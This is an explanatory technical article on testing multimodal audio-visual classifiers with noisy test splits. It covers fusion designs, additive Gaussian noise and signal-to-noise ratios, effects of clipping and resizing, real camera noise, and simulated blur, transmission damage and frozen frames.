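# Robustness of multimodal classifiers to Gaussian noise and sensor faults, and the design of clean and noisy test splits

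## What is a multimodal classifier, and what does a noisy test split measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers take one kind of input, such as a photograph or a sound recording. A multimodal classifier takes several kinds and returns a single prediction. Each kind of input is called a modality. *MULTIBENCH* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of fifteen multimodal datasets, defines a modality as "a way in which a signal exists or is experienced". Some multimodal systems combine video with sound, hospital systems combine scans with laboratory values, and some pedestrian detectors combine a colour camera with a thermal one.

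One reason to combine modalities is that sensors often fail separately. A fogged lens does not affect the microphone, so the sound may still be enough to identify the class when the picture is not. Researchers usually test whether a given classifier has this advantage by corrupting the test data on purpose and scoring the classifier again. The corrupted copy is the noisy test split.

### One clip, from sensors to label

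*VGGSound* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of about 200,000 ten-second YouTube clips. Each clip has exactly one of 309 labels, such as "baby laughter", and the source of the sound is visible. The camera records a sequence of colour frames, and the microphone records a waveform, which is a long list of air-pressure values.

Gong, Rouditchenko and colleagues (2022) describe CAV-MAE, a model for such clips, in *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder*. The model's software converts the audio into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency and moment. It slides a 25-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds, measures the energy in 128 frequency bands at each step, and cuts the resulting chart into 512 squares. It also takes one frame per second from the video, crops each frame to 224 by 224 pixels, and cuts it into 196 squares.

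Each modality then goes through its own encoder, a neural network that turns raw input into a list of numbers (features) that a later layer can use to tell the classes apart. CAV-MAE's two encoders have eleven layers each. A single joint layer processes the sound and picture features together, a step called fusion. A last layer turns the result into a score for each of the 309 classes, and the highest score gives the label. The model repeats this process for each of the ten frames and averages the ten predictions.

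That averaging affects how much harm noise can do. One ruined frame affects one pass out of ten, while a hiss over the whole soundtrack affects all ten. The model never compares one frame with another, so a frozen frame has the same effect as counting an earlier frame twice.

### Where the modalities meet

Textbooks divide fusion into three kinds. Early fusion joins the modalities' data, intermediate fusion joins their features, and late fusion combines the predictions of separate classifiers. *Dynamic Alignment and Calibration for Multimodal Learning* (2026) still uses this scheme. For transformers, the type of network that CAV-MAE uses, *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion* (2021) classifies fusion by how many layers mix the modalities. Fusion is early if every layer does, late if none does, and "mid fusion" in between. CAV-MAE has eleven separate layers and one shared layer, so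 it is an intermediate design close to late fusion.

Papers use the names of fusion types inconsistently. *BanClickThumb* (2026), on clickbait detection in Bengali YouTube videos, uses "early fusion" for running two encoders, concatenating their features and training one classifier on the result. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) does nearly the same thing, removing the output layer from each single-modality classifier to turn it into an encoder, and calls it intermediate fusion. Liang and colleagues call it late fusion. Two papers that both report on the robustness of "late fusion" may therefore have tested different architectures, and only the diagram or formula shows which one each paper used.

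In the narrower and more useful sense, late fusion combines finished predictions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, write it as

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w^m f^m(x^{(m)})$$

where $x^{(m)}$ is the input from modality $m$, $f^m$ is the classifier for that modality alone, and $w^m$ is the weight on its prediction. In static fusion the weights are constants. *BanClickThumb* has a single number between 0 and 1 for the text, with the remainder going to the image, and tunes it on held-out data. The metastasis paper sets each weight in proportion to that classifier's validation score. Either way, every sample gets the same weights, however good or bad its picture or sound happens to be.

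Dynamic fusion replaces the constant weight with a function of the sample, $w^m(x)$. In a toy example with two labels, laughter and crying, the sound classifier gives laughter a probability of 0.8 on a clean clip and the picture classifier gives it 0.6. Equal weights yield 0.7 and the correct label. If a vacuum cleaner runs next to the microphone and the sound classifier's probability drops to 0.1, equal weights yield 0.35 and the wrong label, crying, even though the picture classifier is still correct. A dynamic scheme that reduced the sound weight to 0.1 and raised the picture weight to 0.9 would yield 0.55, and the prediction would again be laughter.

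The hard part is estimating that small weight from the damaged clip itself, without a label. Zhang and colleagues prove that the upper bound on error for dynamic late fusion is no higher than the bound for static fusion under two conditions. Each modality's weight must average out to its static value, and it must not tend to rise when that modality's prediction gets worse. The proof covers two-class problems and compares only bounds, so it does not guarantee that any particular scheme will outperform static fusion. The second condition is critical. If noise leaves the sound classifier wrong but very confident, a scheme that uses confidence as a measure of quality will raise that classifier's weight when it should lower it.

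### Unimodal baselines and the dominant modality

In the vacuum-cleaner case, the picture classifier alone would have beaten the static fused model. A classifier trained and tested on only one modality is called a unimodal baseline. It differs from a fused model with one input switched off, because the fused model learned to work with both. An encoder trained inside a joint model can also end up weaker than the same encoder trained alone, as Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data*. Scoring the fused model with its sound muted would therefore give too low a baseline.

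The dominant modality is the one carrying most of the usable evidence for a given dataset or model. Chen and colleagues chose VGGSound's classes for their sounds, so sound tends to dominate there. For example, a silent picture of a baby with its mouth open could show laughter or crying. In other audio-visual clips, the picture can be more informative. The survey describes a clip labelled "meeting" that clearly shows the meeting but has street traffic as its soundtrack. The dominant modality can also change with conditions, since thermal images are usually more informative than colour images at night and less informative by day.

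A fused model tends to rely on its dominant modality during training and leave the other underdeveloped, so the same noise can be nearly harmless or ruinous depending on which input it affects. A robustness figure means little without the name of the modality that was corrupted.

### What the corrupted copy adds

Researchers divide a dataset into training, validation and test data. They use the training data to set the model's internal parameters. The model does not train on the validation data, which researchers use for choices such as the fusion weight or when to stop training. The test data give the final score. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives two rules: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." VGGSound has between 130 and 900 training clips per class, 20 for validation and 50 for testing,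 which makes 15,450 test clips. With 50 test clips per class, one clip changes the accuracy for a class such as "baby laughter" by two percentage points.

The clean score is accuracy on those test clips as collected. "Clean" means only that nobody has added anything to the clips, which come from ordinary YouTube videos and already contain any background noise in the original recordings.

The noisy split uses the same clips and labels as the clean split but applies a stated corruption, such as random values added to every pixel or crowd noise under the soundtrack. The trained model is also the same, so any change in the score comes from the corruption. New recordings made in a noisy place would not allow that inference, because the babies, rooms and cameras would differ too.

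Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave this idea its standard form for photographs. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that $f(x) = y$, that is, that the classifier $f$ returns the true label $y$ for an input $x$. Their corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right]$$

the accuracy on inputs that a corruption $c$ has altered, averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions. Ideally each corruption would count as often as it turns up in the world. In practice nobody knows those frequencies, and benchmarks mostly give every corruption equal weight, so that frost on the lens counts as much as a dim room. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies fifteen corruptions at five severities to held-out images, and they ask that nobody train on the results.

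With several modalities, the designer of a noisy test split must also decide which ones to corrupt, such as the sound, the picture, or both. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) corrupts both at once in matching ways, so that visible rain comes with the sound of rain. It does this for four datasets, including VGGSound. This imitates bad weather well, but it cannot show whether a working camera makes up for a broken microphone, because it leaves neither modality intact.

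### Attacks, missing inputs and wrong labels

Noise in this sense is one of several problems that can affect a clip, and papers do not always distinguish them. A corruption is an accidental change in how the input looks or sounds that leaves its content the same and isn't designed to fool the model. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines the term in roughly this way for images.

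In an adversarial attack, the attacker searches for the small change that most harms a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over $C$, and adversarial robustness as worst-case accuracy under any change within a small size limit. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on a much fainter signal designed to cause errors. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the Act as making a similar distinction for high-risk systems, with unintentional faults falling under robustness and deliberate manipulation under cybersecurity.

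A missing modality is an input that is entirely absent. *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual reasons, including cost, privacy and lost data. The system often knows that an input is missing and can switch to a model that does without it, whereas a noisy input is not marked as noisy. The distinction between missing and noisy inputs is a convention, and papers differ on it. Maharana and colleagues treat random silences in the soundtrack as a corruption, while Liang and colleagues group noisy and missing inputs together under robustness.

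A label can be wrong even when the input is perfect. This fault is the easiest to confuse with sensor noise because the literature also calls it "noise". *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026), for example, is about incorrect labels, not hiss or blur. According to Google's *Baby laughter* page for AudioSet, another large collection of YouTube clips, Google checked ten random clips from the class and found eight labels accurate. Ten clips are too few to establish an error rate, but if a fifth of the test labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would appear to misclassify a fifth of the clips in both the clean and noisy copies.

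### Two claims that can come apart

A noisy split can support two different claims about a fused model, and papers use "robust" for both. The first is that the model keeps its accuracy, so its noisy score stays close to its clean one. The second is that it still beats every unimodal baseline on the same noisy copy. The invented figures below, for two datasets with noise only in the audio, show how each claim can hold without the other.

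| Accuracy in % (invented) | Clean copy | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen clips: fused model | 70 | 68 |
| Kitchen clips: sound alone | 40 | 15 |
| Kitchen clips: picture alone | 72 | 72 |
| Laughter clips: fused model | 85 | 60 |
| Laughter clips: sound alone | 80 | 20 |
| Laughter clips: picture alone | 50 | 50 |

On the kitchen clips, the fused model loses only two points under noise, but the picture classifier beats it on both the clean and noisy copies, so using the picture alone would be better. On the laughter clips, the fused model drops 25 points from its clean score of 85, but it is still the best model on the noisy copy, ten points ahead of the picture alone. The best single modality changes from sound on the clean copy to picture on the noisy one, so comparing the fused model only with sound on the noisy copy would have made it look 30 points better.

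Someone who already runs the system wants to know how far its accuracy will fall when its inputs are noisy or a sensor fails, while someone deciding whether to pay for a second sensor needs to know how the system compares with the baselines. A small drop in accuracy is much easier to get by accident than an advantage over the baselines, because a model that barely uses its sound input will keep its accuracy however noisy the sound is.

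## What exactly is added when data are given white Gaussian noise?

The simplest way to build a noisy test copy is to add random numbers to the clean one. Like a soundtrack, a photograph is a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue brightness for every pixel, so one recipe serves for both:

$$x' = x + n, \qquad n_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $x$ is the clean list, $x'$ is the noisy copy and $n$ is a list of the same length. A random number generator draws each entry $n_i$ from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the noise, with about 68% of draws within $\sigma$ of zero and about 95% within $2\sigma$. Because the mean is zero, the noise makes a picture grainier without making it brighter or darker overall.

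The full name is additive white Gaussian noise. "Additive" means that the noise is a separate term whose size does not depend on the signal, so it adds hiss even to the silent parts of a soundtrack. Maharana and colleagues instead put speckle noise on soundtracks, multiplying each Gaussian draw by the sound value at that moment, which leaves silent parts unchanged.

Independence means that the noise added to one pixel, for example, does not help predict the noise added to any other. Independent draws with the same $\sigma$ produce "white" noise, which has the same average power at every frequency, much as white light mixes all the colours. In a soundtrack it is a steady hiss with no pitch. In a picture, frequency means how quickly brightness changes from place to place, and white noise includes everything from broad blotches to the finest grain.

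"Gaussian" describes only how often each noise value occurs. Salt-and-pepper noise, which sets scattered values to an extreme, can be white without being Gaussian. Blurred Gaussian noise still follows a bell curve but is no longer white, because blurring makes neighbouring pixels share some of the same random draws.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

A value of $\sigma$ means little until one knows how large the signal is. Noise that drowns a whisper goes unnoticed under a shout. Engineers therefore report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the signal's power divided by the noise's power, where power is the mean of the squared values. They usually write it in decibels:

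$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{sig}}{P_n}$$

At an SNR of 0 dB, signal and noise have equal power. At 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at negative values the noise is stronger. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the noise power, which lowers the SNR by about 6 dB.

To mix a given noise into a clip at a chosen SNR, one adjusts a volume factor $\beta$ on the noise. Multiplying every value by $\beta$ multiplies the power by $\beta^2$, so the condition is $P_{sig} / (\beta^2 P_n) = 10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10}$, and solving for $\beta$ gives

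$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{P_{sig}}{10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10} \, P_n}}$$

Maharana and colleagues use this factor. For example, a clip of baby laughter might have values between −1 and 1 and a power of 0.01, and a vacuum-cleaner recording might have a power of 0.04. For a target signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, $\beta = \sqrt{0.01 / (10 \times 0.04)} \approx 0.158$. The scaled vacuum cleaner then has a power of $0.158^2 \times 0.04 \approx 0.001$, a tenth of the laughter's. For 0 dB, the factor rises to 0.5.

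White Gaussian noise drawn with $\sigma = 1$ has a power of almost exactly 1, so $\beta$ is the $\sigma$ of the noise in the final mix. The benchmark's five severity levels for sound run from 40 dB down to 0 dB in steps of 10. On the laughter clip, $\sigma$ rises from 0.001 at level 1 to 0.1 at level 5, a ten-thousandfold increase in noise power.

Because $P_{sig}$ is an average over the whole clip, the SNR can vary within the clip. If the baby laughs for two seconds and is silent for the other eight, the laughter has five times the average power. At a nominal 0 dB, those two seconds have an SNR of 7 dB and the other eight contain only noise. The formula also scales the noise to the loudness of the clip, so a quiet clip gets quiet noise, whereas the noise from a real vacuum cleaner doesn't depend on how loud the baby is. A test with a fixed SNR is therefore easier on quiet clips than a test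 with noise of fixed loudness.

For pictures, the mean squared value is a poor measure of the signal, because a plain grey wall has plenty of power and no content. A photograph with an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, has a mean square of 18,000 but a variance of only 3,600. Choosing one or the other as "signal power" moves the SNR by 7 dB. Image engineers often sidestep the matter with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which puts the largest possible value in place of the signal:

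$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{\sigma}$$

For unclipped noise, this depends only on $\sigma$ and the pixel scale, so it is the same for every picture.

### What does a noise level of 10 mean?

Papers often give the noise strength as a number without a scale. Zhang and colleagues test their dynamic fusion method on images corrupted with zero-mean Gaussian noise of variance $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is 0, 5 or 10, with 20 in a further experiment. They do not state whether the pixels run from 0 to 255, run from 0 to 1, or have already been normalised, meaning shifted and rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the dataset.

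The figures below are for photographs whose brightness has a standard deviation of 60 grey levels, with the variance taken as signal power and clipping ignored.

| Reading of "10" | $\sigma$ in grey levels | Peak SNR | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 10, pixels from 0 to 255 | 3.2 | 38 dB | 26 dB |
| Standard deviation 10, pixels from 0 to 255 | 10 | 28 dB | 16 dB |
| Variance 10, inputs normalised to unit variance | 190 | 3 dB | −10 dB |
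| Variance 10, pixels from 0 to 1 | 806 | −10 dB | −23 dB |

Gaussian noise with a variance of 10 is barely visible on pixels that range from 0 to 255. On inputs normalised to unit variance, noise with the same variance has ten times the power of the image. Relative to the image, that is 3,600 times as much noise power as in the first case.

*Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of protocol. Its image-only classifier for photographs of 101 dishes falls from 64.62% accuracy on clean pictures to 33.03% at $\varepsilon = 10$. The paper describes the noise as applied to 50% of modalities. If that means half of the photographs, the score is about what one would get by making those photographs unrecognisable and leaving the rest clean: half of 64.62 is 32.31, and guessing among 101 dishes adds about half a point. On the 0–255 pixel scale, a variance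 of 10 is a standard deviation of only 3.2 grey levels, which is very unlikely to do that to a classifier, so the noise in this line of work is probably far heavier than "variance 10" suggests.

The noise setting $\varepsilon$ also does not represent the same physical quantity in every modality. Gong and colleagues use the values 0, 5 and 10 for Gaussian noise on images, salt noise on images, blanked-out text and SNR-based noise on sound. For sound, $\varepsilon$ cannot be the SNR in decibels, because $\varepsilon = 0$ means clean data, while an SNR of 0 dB would mean noise as powerful as the voice.

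Software libraries state their units, but their default noise strengths differ. PyTorch's *GaussianNoise* has a default $\sigma$ of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is 25.5 grey levels in an 8-bit image, or a peak SNR of 20 dB. *GaussNoise* in Albumentations, a popular library for altering training images, picks $\sigma$ at random between 0.2 and 0.44 of the maximum pixel value, or 51 to 112 grey levels. An example elsewhere in Albumentations' documentation, for a function of the same name, sets a variance of 50 to 100 on an 8-bit image, which is a $\sigma$ of only 7 to 10. It also sets the mean to 10, which brightens the whole image. A paper that reports "default Gaussian noise" needs to name the library and its version.

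### Where the noise goes in

Software shrinks and crops an image's raw pixels, then normalises them into a tensor, the array of numbers that the network takes as input. The encoder then turns the tensor into features. Testers can add noise at any of these stages, and the same $\sigma$ produces a different test at each one.

Noise added to raw pixels comes closest to a faulty sensor, because every later preprocessing step acts on it. Noise added to the normalised tensor skips resizing and usually clipping, so the network can receive a pixel brighter than white, which no image file could contain.

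The difference between adding noise to the raw signal and adding it to the processed input is larger for sound. Hiss in the waveform raises the quiet cells of a spectrogram and barely alters the loud ones, whereas noise added to the finished spectrogram shifts every cell up or down by the same typical amount. To prepare spectrograms for CAV-MAE, Maharana and colleagues divide by a standard deviation of 4.4849. Because the spectrogram holds natural logarithms of energy, noise with $\sigma = 1$ on the normalised version typically multiplies or divides the energy in a cell by about 90. Background sound can raise a cell's energy that much, but it rarely lowers it.

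Yarici and AlRegib (2026), in *MER-DG*, add the noise later still. Their classifier recognises kitchen actions such as cutting and pouring from video and sound. They add Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ of 0.5 or 1.0 to the output of one encoder, either the 2,304 video features or the 512 audio features, and leave the other encoder's output unchanged. They call this input corruption in their appendix, but both encoders process clean inputs. The test therefore covers the fusion step and the final classifier, and would miss an encoder that fails on grainy frames.

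Noise that enters through the camera also has a different structure from noise added directly to the features. If the encoder were a linear map, $z = Wx$, white noise on $x$ would produce feature noise with covariance $\sigma^2 W W^\top$, so features that depend on the same pixels would generally have correlated errors. Independent noise added to each feature lacks this correlation.

Differences in feature scale also complicate comparisons between models. Yarici and AlRegib's method adds a training penalty for any feature whose standard deviation across a batch is below 1. Where the penalty works, noise with $\sigma = 1.0$ gives an SNR of 0 dB or higher. The ordinary fusion model has no such penalty, and if its features had a standard deviation of 0.5, the same noise would give an SNR of −6 dB. With that noise on the video features, the penalised model loses 6.55 points of accuracy and the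 ordinary one loses 7.95. Some of this difference could arise because the noise is weaker relative to the penalised model's features. Setting the noise in proportion to each model's own feature spread would show whether it does.

*Group Cognition Learning* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses short video segments rated for sentiment and adds what it describes as simulated sensor noise. This is independent Gaussian noise, with $\sigma$ from 0 to 20, added to the "raw feature space" of language, sound and vision at once. The effect of a given $\sigma$ depends on the scale of the feature. At $\sigma = 20$, the SNR would be 8 dB for a pitch in hertz with a standard deviation of 50, but −38 dB for a quantity between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Using a single $\sigma$ for all modalities can therefore bury one of them in noise and hardly affect another. The sensor analogy is weakest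 for language, because a bad microphone can turn one word into another but does not add small random amounts to the numbers that represent the word.

### Clipping, rounding and resizing

Adding noise to a pixel often produces a value below 0 or above 255. Most programs clip such values to the nearest limit, and PyTorch's noise function does so by default. After clipping, the noise no longer has zero mean in very dark or very bright areas. On a black pixel, every negative draw becomes 0 and the positive draws are kept, so the noise averages $\sigma / \sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. With $\sigma = 25.5$, black areas brighten by about 10 grey levels and white areas darken by as much, while the middle greys keep their average.

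At the top of Albumentations' default range, a $\sigma$ of 112, clipping raises black to about 44 on average and lowers white to about 211, which removes a third of the contrast. About a quarter of mid-grey values are clipped to black or white. A fall in accuracy at that setting is partly due to the lower contrast. Clipping also reduces the noise's standard deviation in black areas to 58% of the nominal figure, so a peak SNR calculated from the nominal $\sigma$ overstates the damage there.

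Converting to 8-bit whole numbers without clipping can distort the image more, because values above 255 may wrap round. A value of 260 becomes 4, for example, so a bright sky fills with black specks.

Rounding to whole grey levels matters only when the noise is very faint. It adds an error with a variance of 1/12, which is negligible compared with a noise variance of 10. With $\sigma = 0.2$, however, a draw changes the pixel only if its magnitude exceeds half a grey level. About 1% of draws do this, so rounding removes nearly all the noise when the program saves the file.

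Resizing has a much bigger effect. Suppose the software halves a picture's width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block. The noise in each new pixel is $(n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4)/4$. The four draws are independent, so their sum has variance $4\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by 4 divides its variance by 16, which leaves a variance of $\sigma^2/4$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma/2$. Averaging $k \times k$ blocks likewise reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/k$.

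If the original frame is 896 pixels square and the tester adds noise with $\sigma = 25.5$ before shrinking it to CAV-MAE's 224 by 224, the noise reaching the network has a $\sigma$ of about 6.4, and the peak SNR is 32 dB. Adding the same noise after shrinking gives a peak SNR of 20 dB. Two papers could therefore both report "Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.1$" when the noise power reaching the network differs by a factor of sixteen.

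The rule $\sigma/k$ holds only for plain averaging of independent draws. Some resizing methods use only a few of the original pixels and so remove less noise. Albumentations can generate its noise at a lower resolution to save time, so that a block of pixels shares one draw, and averaging inside that block removes no noise. By default it also uses a single draw for red, green and blue, which produces grey grain instead of the coloured grain that independent draws would produce.

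### A fresh pattern for each frame, or one fixed pattern

If a scene stands still and each of $n$ frames has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging the frames reduces the noise variance to $\sigma^2/n$ and the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging ten frames, for example, reduces a $\sigma$ of 25.5 to about 8. Independent noise flickers from frame to frame, but if every frame has the same noise pattern, the pattern stays still and averaging doesn't reduce it.

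PyTorch's function gives every frame different noise. Maharana and colleagues corrupt every frame and vary the pattern from clip to clip, but they do not specify whether frames within a clip share a pattern. This matters if a classifier scores ten frames separately and averages the predictions. Errors that differ from frame to frame partly cancel, although not exactly by the $\sqrt{n}$ rule, because a neural network is not linear. A shared pattern tends to push all ten predictions the same way. Whether frames share a pattern makes no difference if the model takes a single randomly chosen frame, as Maharana and colleagues describe for CAV-MAE.

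### How real camera noise differs

A camera pixel works by counting electrons that light has knocked loose. Light arrives in separate photons at random moments, so two exposures of the same wall give slightly different counts. This is shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$. The electronics that measure the charge add read noise, which is roughly Gaussian and has about the same size $r$ at every brightness. The total variance is

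$$\mathrm{Var} = N + r^2$$

In a sensor with a read noise of 5 electrons, a bright pixel with 10,000 electrons has noise with a standard deviation of 100 electrons, or 1% of its signal. For a dark pixel with 100 electrons, the standard deviation is 11 electrons, or 11% of the signal, and for one with 10 electrons it is 59% of the signal. Additive white Gaussian noise uses the same $\sigma$ for all three pixels. A better approximation is Gaussian noise whose variance increases linearly with brightness, although this is still only a coarse match for real sensor noise.

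The camera's own processing then makes the noise in well-lit photographs more even than it was on the sensor, which brings it closer to the simple model. Cameras brighten dark tones to suit the eye, using a curve that is roughly a square root. The slope of $\sqrt{N}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, so shot noise of $\sqrt{N}$ becomes ½ at any brightness. In deep shadow, read noise dominates and the result is no longer constant. At 10 electrons, the same calculation with read noise included gives 0.94, almost twice as much. Night pictures are therefore noisiest in their dark areas, where clipped Gaussian noise is weakest.

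The rest of the processing makes the noise correlated between pixels. Each pixel on most sensors sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so an error in one count affects several pixels. Readout electronics can also shift a whole row at once, which produces faint horizontal stripes. Noise reduction smooths the fine grain, and JPEG compression discards more of it. The remaining noise is mostly soft, coloured blotches several pixels wide. Averaging 2 × 2 blocks halves the standard deviation of white noise but barely changes a blotch eight pixels across, so shrinking a photograph for a classifier removes less of the camera's noise than the $\sigma/k$ rule predicts.

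## How are blurred, frozen and occluded frames and background sound simulated?

Gaussian noise follows the same distribution at every pixel. Most other faults arise at one point between the scene and the classifier, such as the lens, the shutter, the network link or an object in the way, and each needs its own simulation method. Hendrycks and Dietterich's fifteen corruptions include many of these methods for still images, but not for faults that occur only in video, such as a stalled stream.

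Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, made the first attempt to fill this gap for video classifiers. They took 200 classes from Kinetics, a large collection of clips of human actions, and 87 from Something-Something v2 (SSV2), in which people do simple things with everyday objects. They applied twelve corruptions at five severities to the held-out clips to create Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C. They chose these two datasets because the look of the scene often identifies a Kinetics action, while SSV2 labels depend more on what happens over time.

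Six of the twelve corruptions affect each frame on its own: shot noise, rain, fog, and changes in contrast, brightness and saturation. The other six affect a sequence of frames: motion blur, two modes of video compression, bit errors, packet loss and a change of frame rate. *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2022) later introduced a larger suite that includes frozen frames. Some of its entries, such as clips played backwards, are meant to test whether a classifier uses the order of the frames, not to imitate a fault.

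### Blur

A lens focused at the wrong distance spreads each point of the scene into a small disc. Software simulates this by replacing each pixel with the average of the pixels in a circle around it. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (Yi, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for programs that track motion between frames. Its five severities of defocus use radii of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels, so each average covers about 28 pixels at the mildest level and about 314 at the strongest.

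If the camera moves while the shutter is open, each point leaves a streak. The blur kernel is therefore a line whose weights fall away from the centre along a bell curve. Yi, Shi and colleagues increase the blur from a radius of 10 pixels and a standard deviation of 3 to a radius of 20 pixels and a standard deviation of 15. They blur both frames of a pair in the same direction because a shaking platform changes direction slowly.

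A line kernel blurs the whole image, but when a hand moves in front of a still camera, only the hand blurs. To simulate this, Yi, Shi and colleagues start with video at 240 frames per second, interpolate it to 960, and average 7 to 31 neighbouring frames. Thirty-one frames cover 32 milliseconds, almost the whole interval between frames in 30-frame-per-second video, as if the shutter stayed open nearly all the time.

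As with noise, the strength of the blur depends on whether the software applies it before or after resizing the frame. A blur disc with a radius of 10 pixels spans 9% of the width of a 224-pixel frame, but only about 2% of the width of an 896-pixel frame before it is shrunk.

### Damage in transmission

Video codecs compress video by storing most frames as changes from earlier ones. Damage to one part of the stream therefore spreads to later frames until a complete frame arrives. A bit error alters individual values in the stream, and packet loss removes a whole chunk of it. Yi, Yang and colleagues attribute both to imperfect transmission channels. A realistic simulation has to damage the compressed stream and then decode it, because coloured blocks painted onto decoded frames would not spread.

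Yi, Shi and colleagues simulate bit errors with a filter in FFmpeg, a free video-processing program. The filter's noise setting runs from 50 million at the mildest severity to 5 million at the worst. They describe the result as a diagnostic proxy for a bad link. The visible damage also depends on the decoder, which may smear colours or repeat the last good picture, so two laboratories can get different test sets from the same damaged file unless they share the decoded frames.

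Compression degrades a video even when no data is lost in transmission. An encoder can aim for a constant quality or an average bit rate, and at a given bit rate a busy scene loses more quality than a still one. Yi, Shi and colleagues start at 25 megabits per second and halve the bit rate at each severity level, down to about 1.6. They checked that distortion generally grows with each level. The levels are not comparable across faults, so level 3 compression may not be as harmful as level 3 blur.

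### Frozen and dropped frames

Suppose a fault begins at frame $s$ and lasts $k$ frames. A frozen video repeats the last good frame, while a video with dropped frames shows a constant blank $b$:

$$x'_t = x_{s-1} \;\text{(frozen)} \qquad x'_t = b \;\text{(dropped)} \qquad s \le t < s+k$$

Schiappa and colleagues simulate a video that freezes while buffering. They replace randomly chosen frames with the previous frame, and freeze more frames at higher severities. They save the list of affected frames so that every model gets the same test. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Temporal Action Detection Models Against Temporal Corruptions* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces dropped frames with black ones, which can appear when a stream briefly disconnects or when someone digitizes a tape.

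*Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026), a study of video object detectors, blanks frames by filling them with a mean value. This gives the model a different input from a black frame. If pixels have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, normalisation turns an average grey into 0 and black into −2. A paper that reports "zeroed" frames should therefore state whether it zeroed them before or after normalisation.

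Software can usually detect a dropped frame, because nothing arrives or every pixel has the same value, and flag it so that the classifier ignores the camera for that moment. A frozen frame repeats an image the camera captured earlier. It arrives on time, in the right format, with normal brightness and a recognisable scene, so routine checks don't flag it.

Other sensors can also give bad data without appearing to fail. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) simulate ten sensor faults in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* and point out that bad readings can mislead even when they stay within the valid physical range. Their "stuck-at" fault holds one sensor at a constant between 0.15 and 3 standard deviations above its average, so at the low end the constant is an ordinary reading. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) describes cameras and laser scanners that remain connected, synchronised and calibrated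 while their data degrade, so the fusion step receives bad data although neither sensor appears to be missing.

One remedy is to train a detector to supply the missing flag. *M3F-UAV* (2026), a model for low-altitude drones, has a "failure discriminator" that labels each modality reliable or failed and blocks the failed ones. *M3F-UAV* simulates failure by covering the whole image or depth map. A frozen image looks very different from a covered one, so a detector trained only on covered images could easily label it reliable.

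Comparing neighbouring frames is a more promising way to detect frozen frames, since sensor noise makes two real exposures differ even when nothing moves. However, compression can make neighbouring frames of a still scene identical. Checking for jerky motion does not work, because identical frames look perfectly smooth. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025), which scores computer-generated videos of people, tested its measures on real videos with deliberate faults. Its temporal score detected shuffled and reversed frames, but not a series of copies of the first frame.

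The tester should add noise before freezing the frames, because in a real freeze the grain stops along with the picture. Adding fresh noise afterwards makes the grain flicker over a still scene and hides the exact repeats that a comparison of frames would find. The tester also has to decide whether to freeze the sound. If only the camera hangs, the soundtrack continues and drifts out of sync with the picture, whereas a buffering player usually stops both.

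### Ten frames in a row, or ten scattered frames

An object that crosses a 224-pixel frame in one second, at 30 frames per second, moves about 7.5 pixels per frame. If ten isolated frames freeze, each shows the object about 7.5 pixels behind its true position. If ten consecutive frames freeze, the error grows to about 75 pixels before the picture jumps forward. Neighbouring frames can easily fill the isolated gaps but not the long one.

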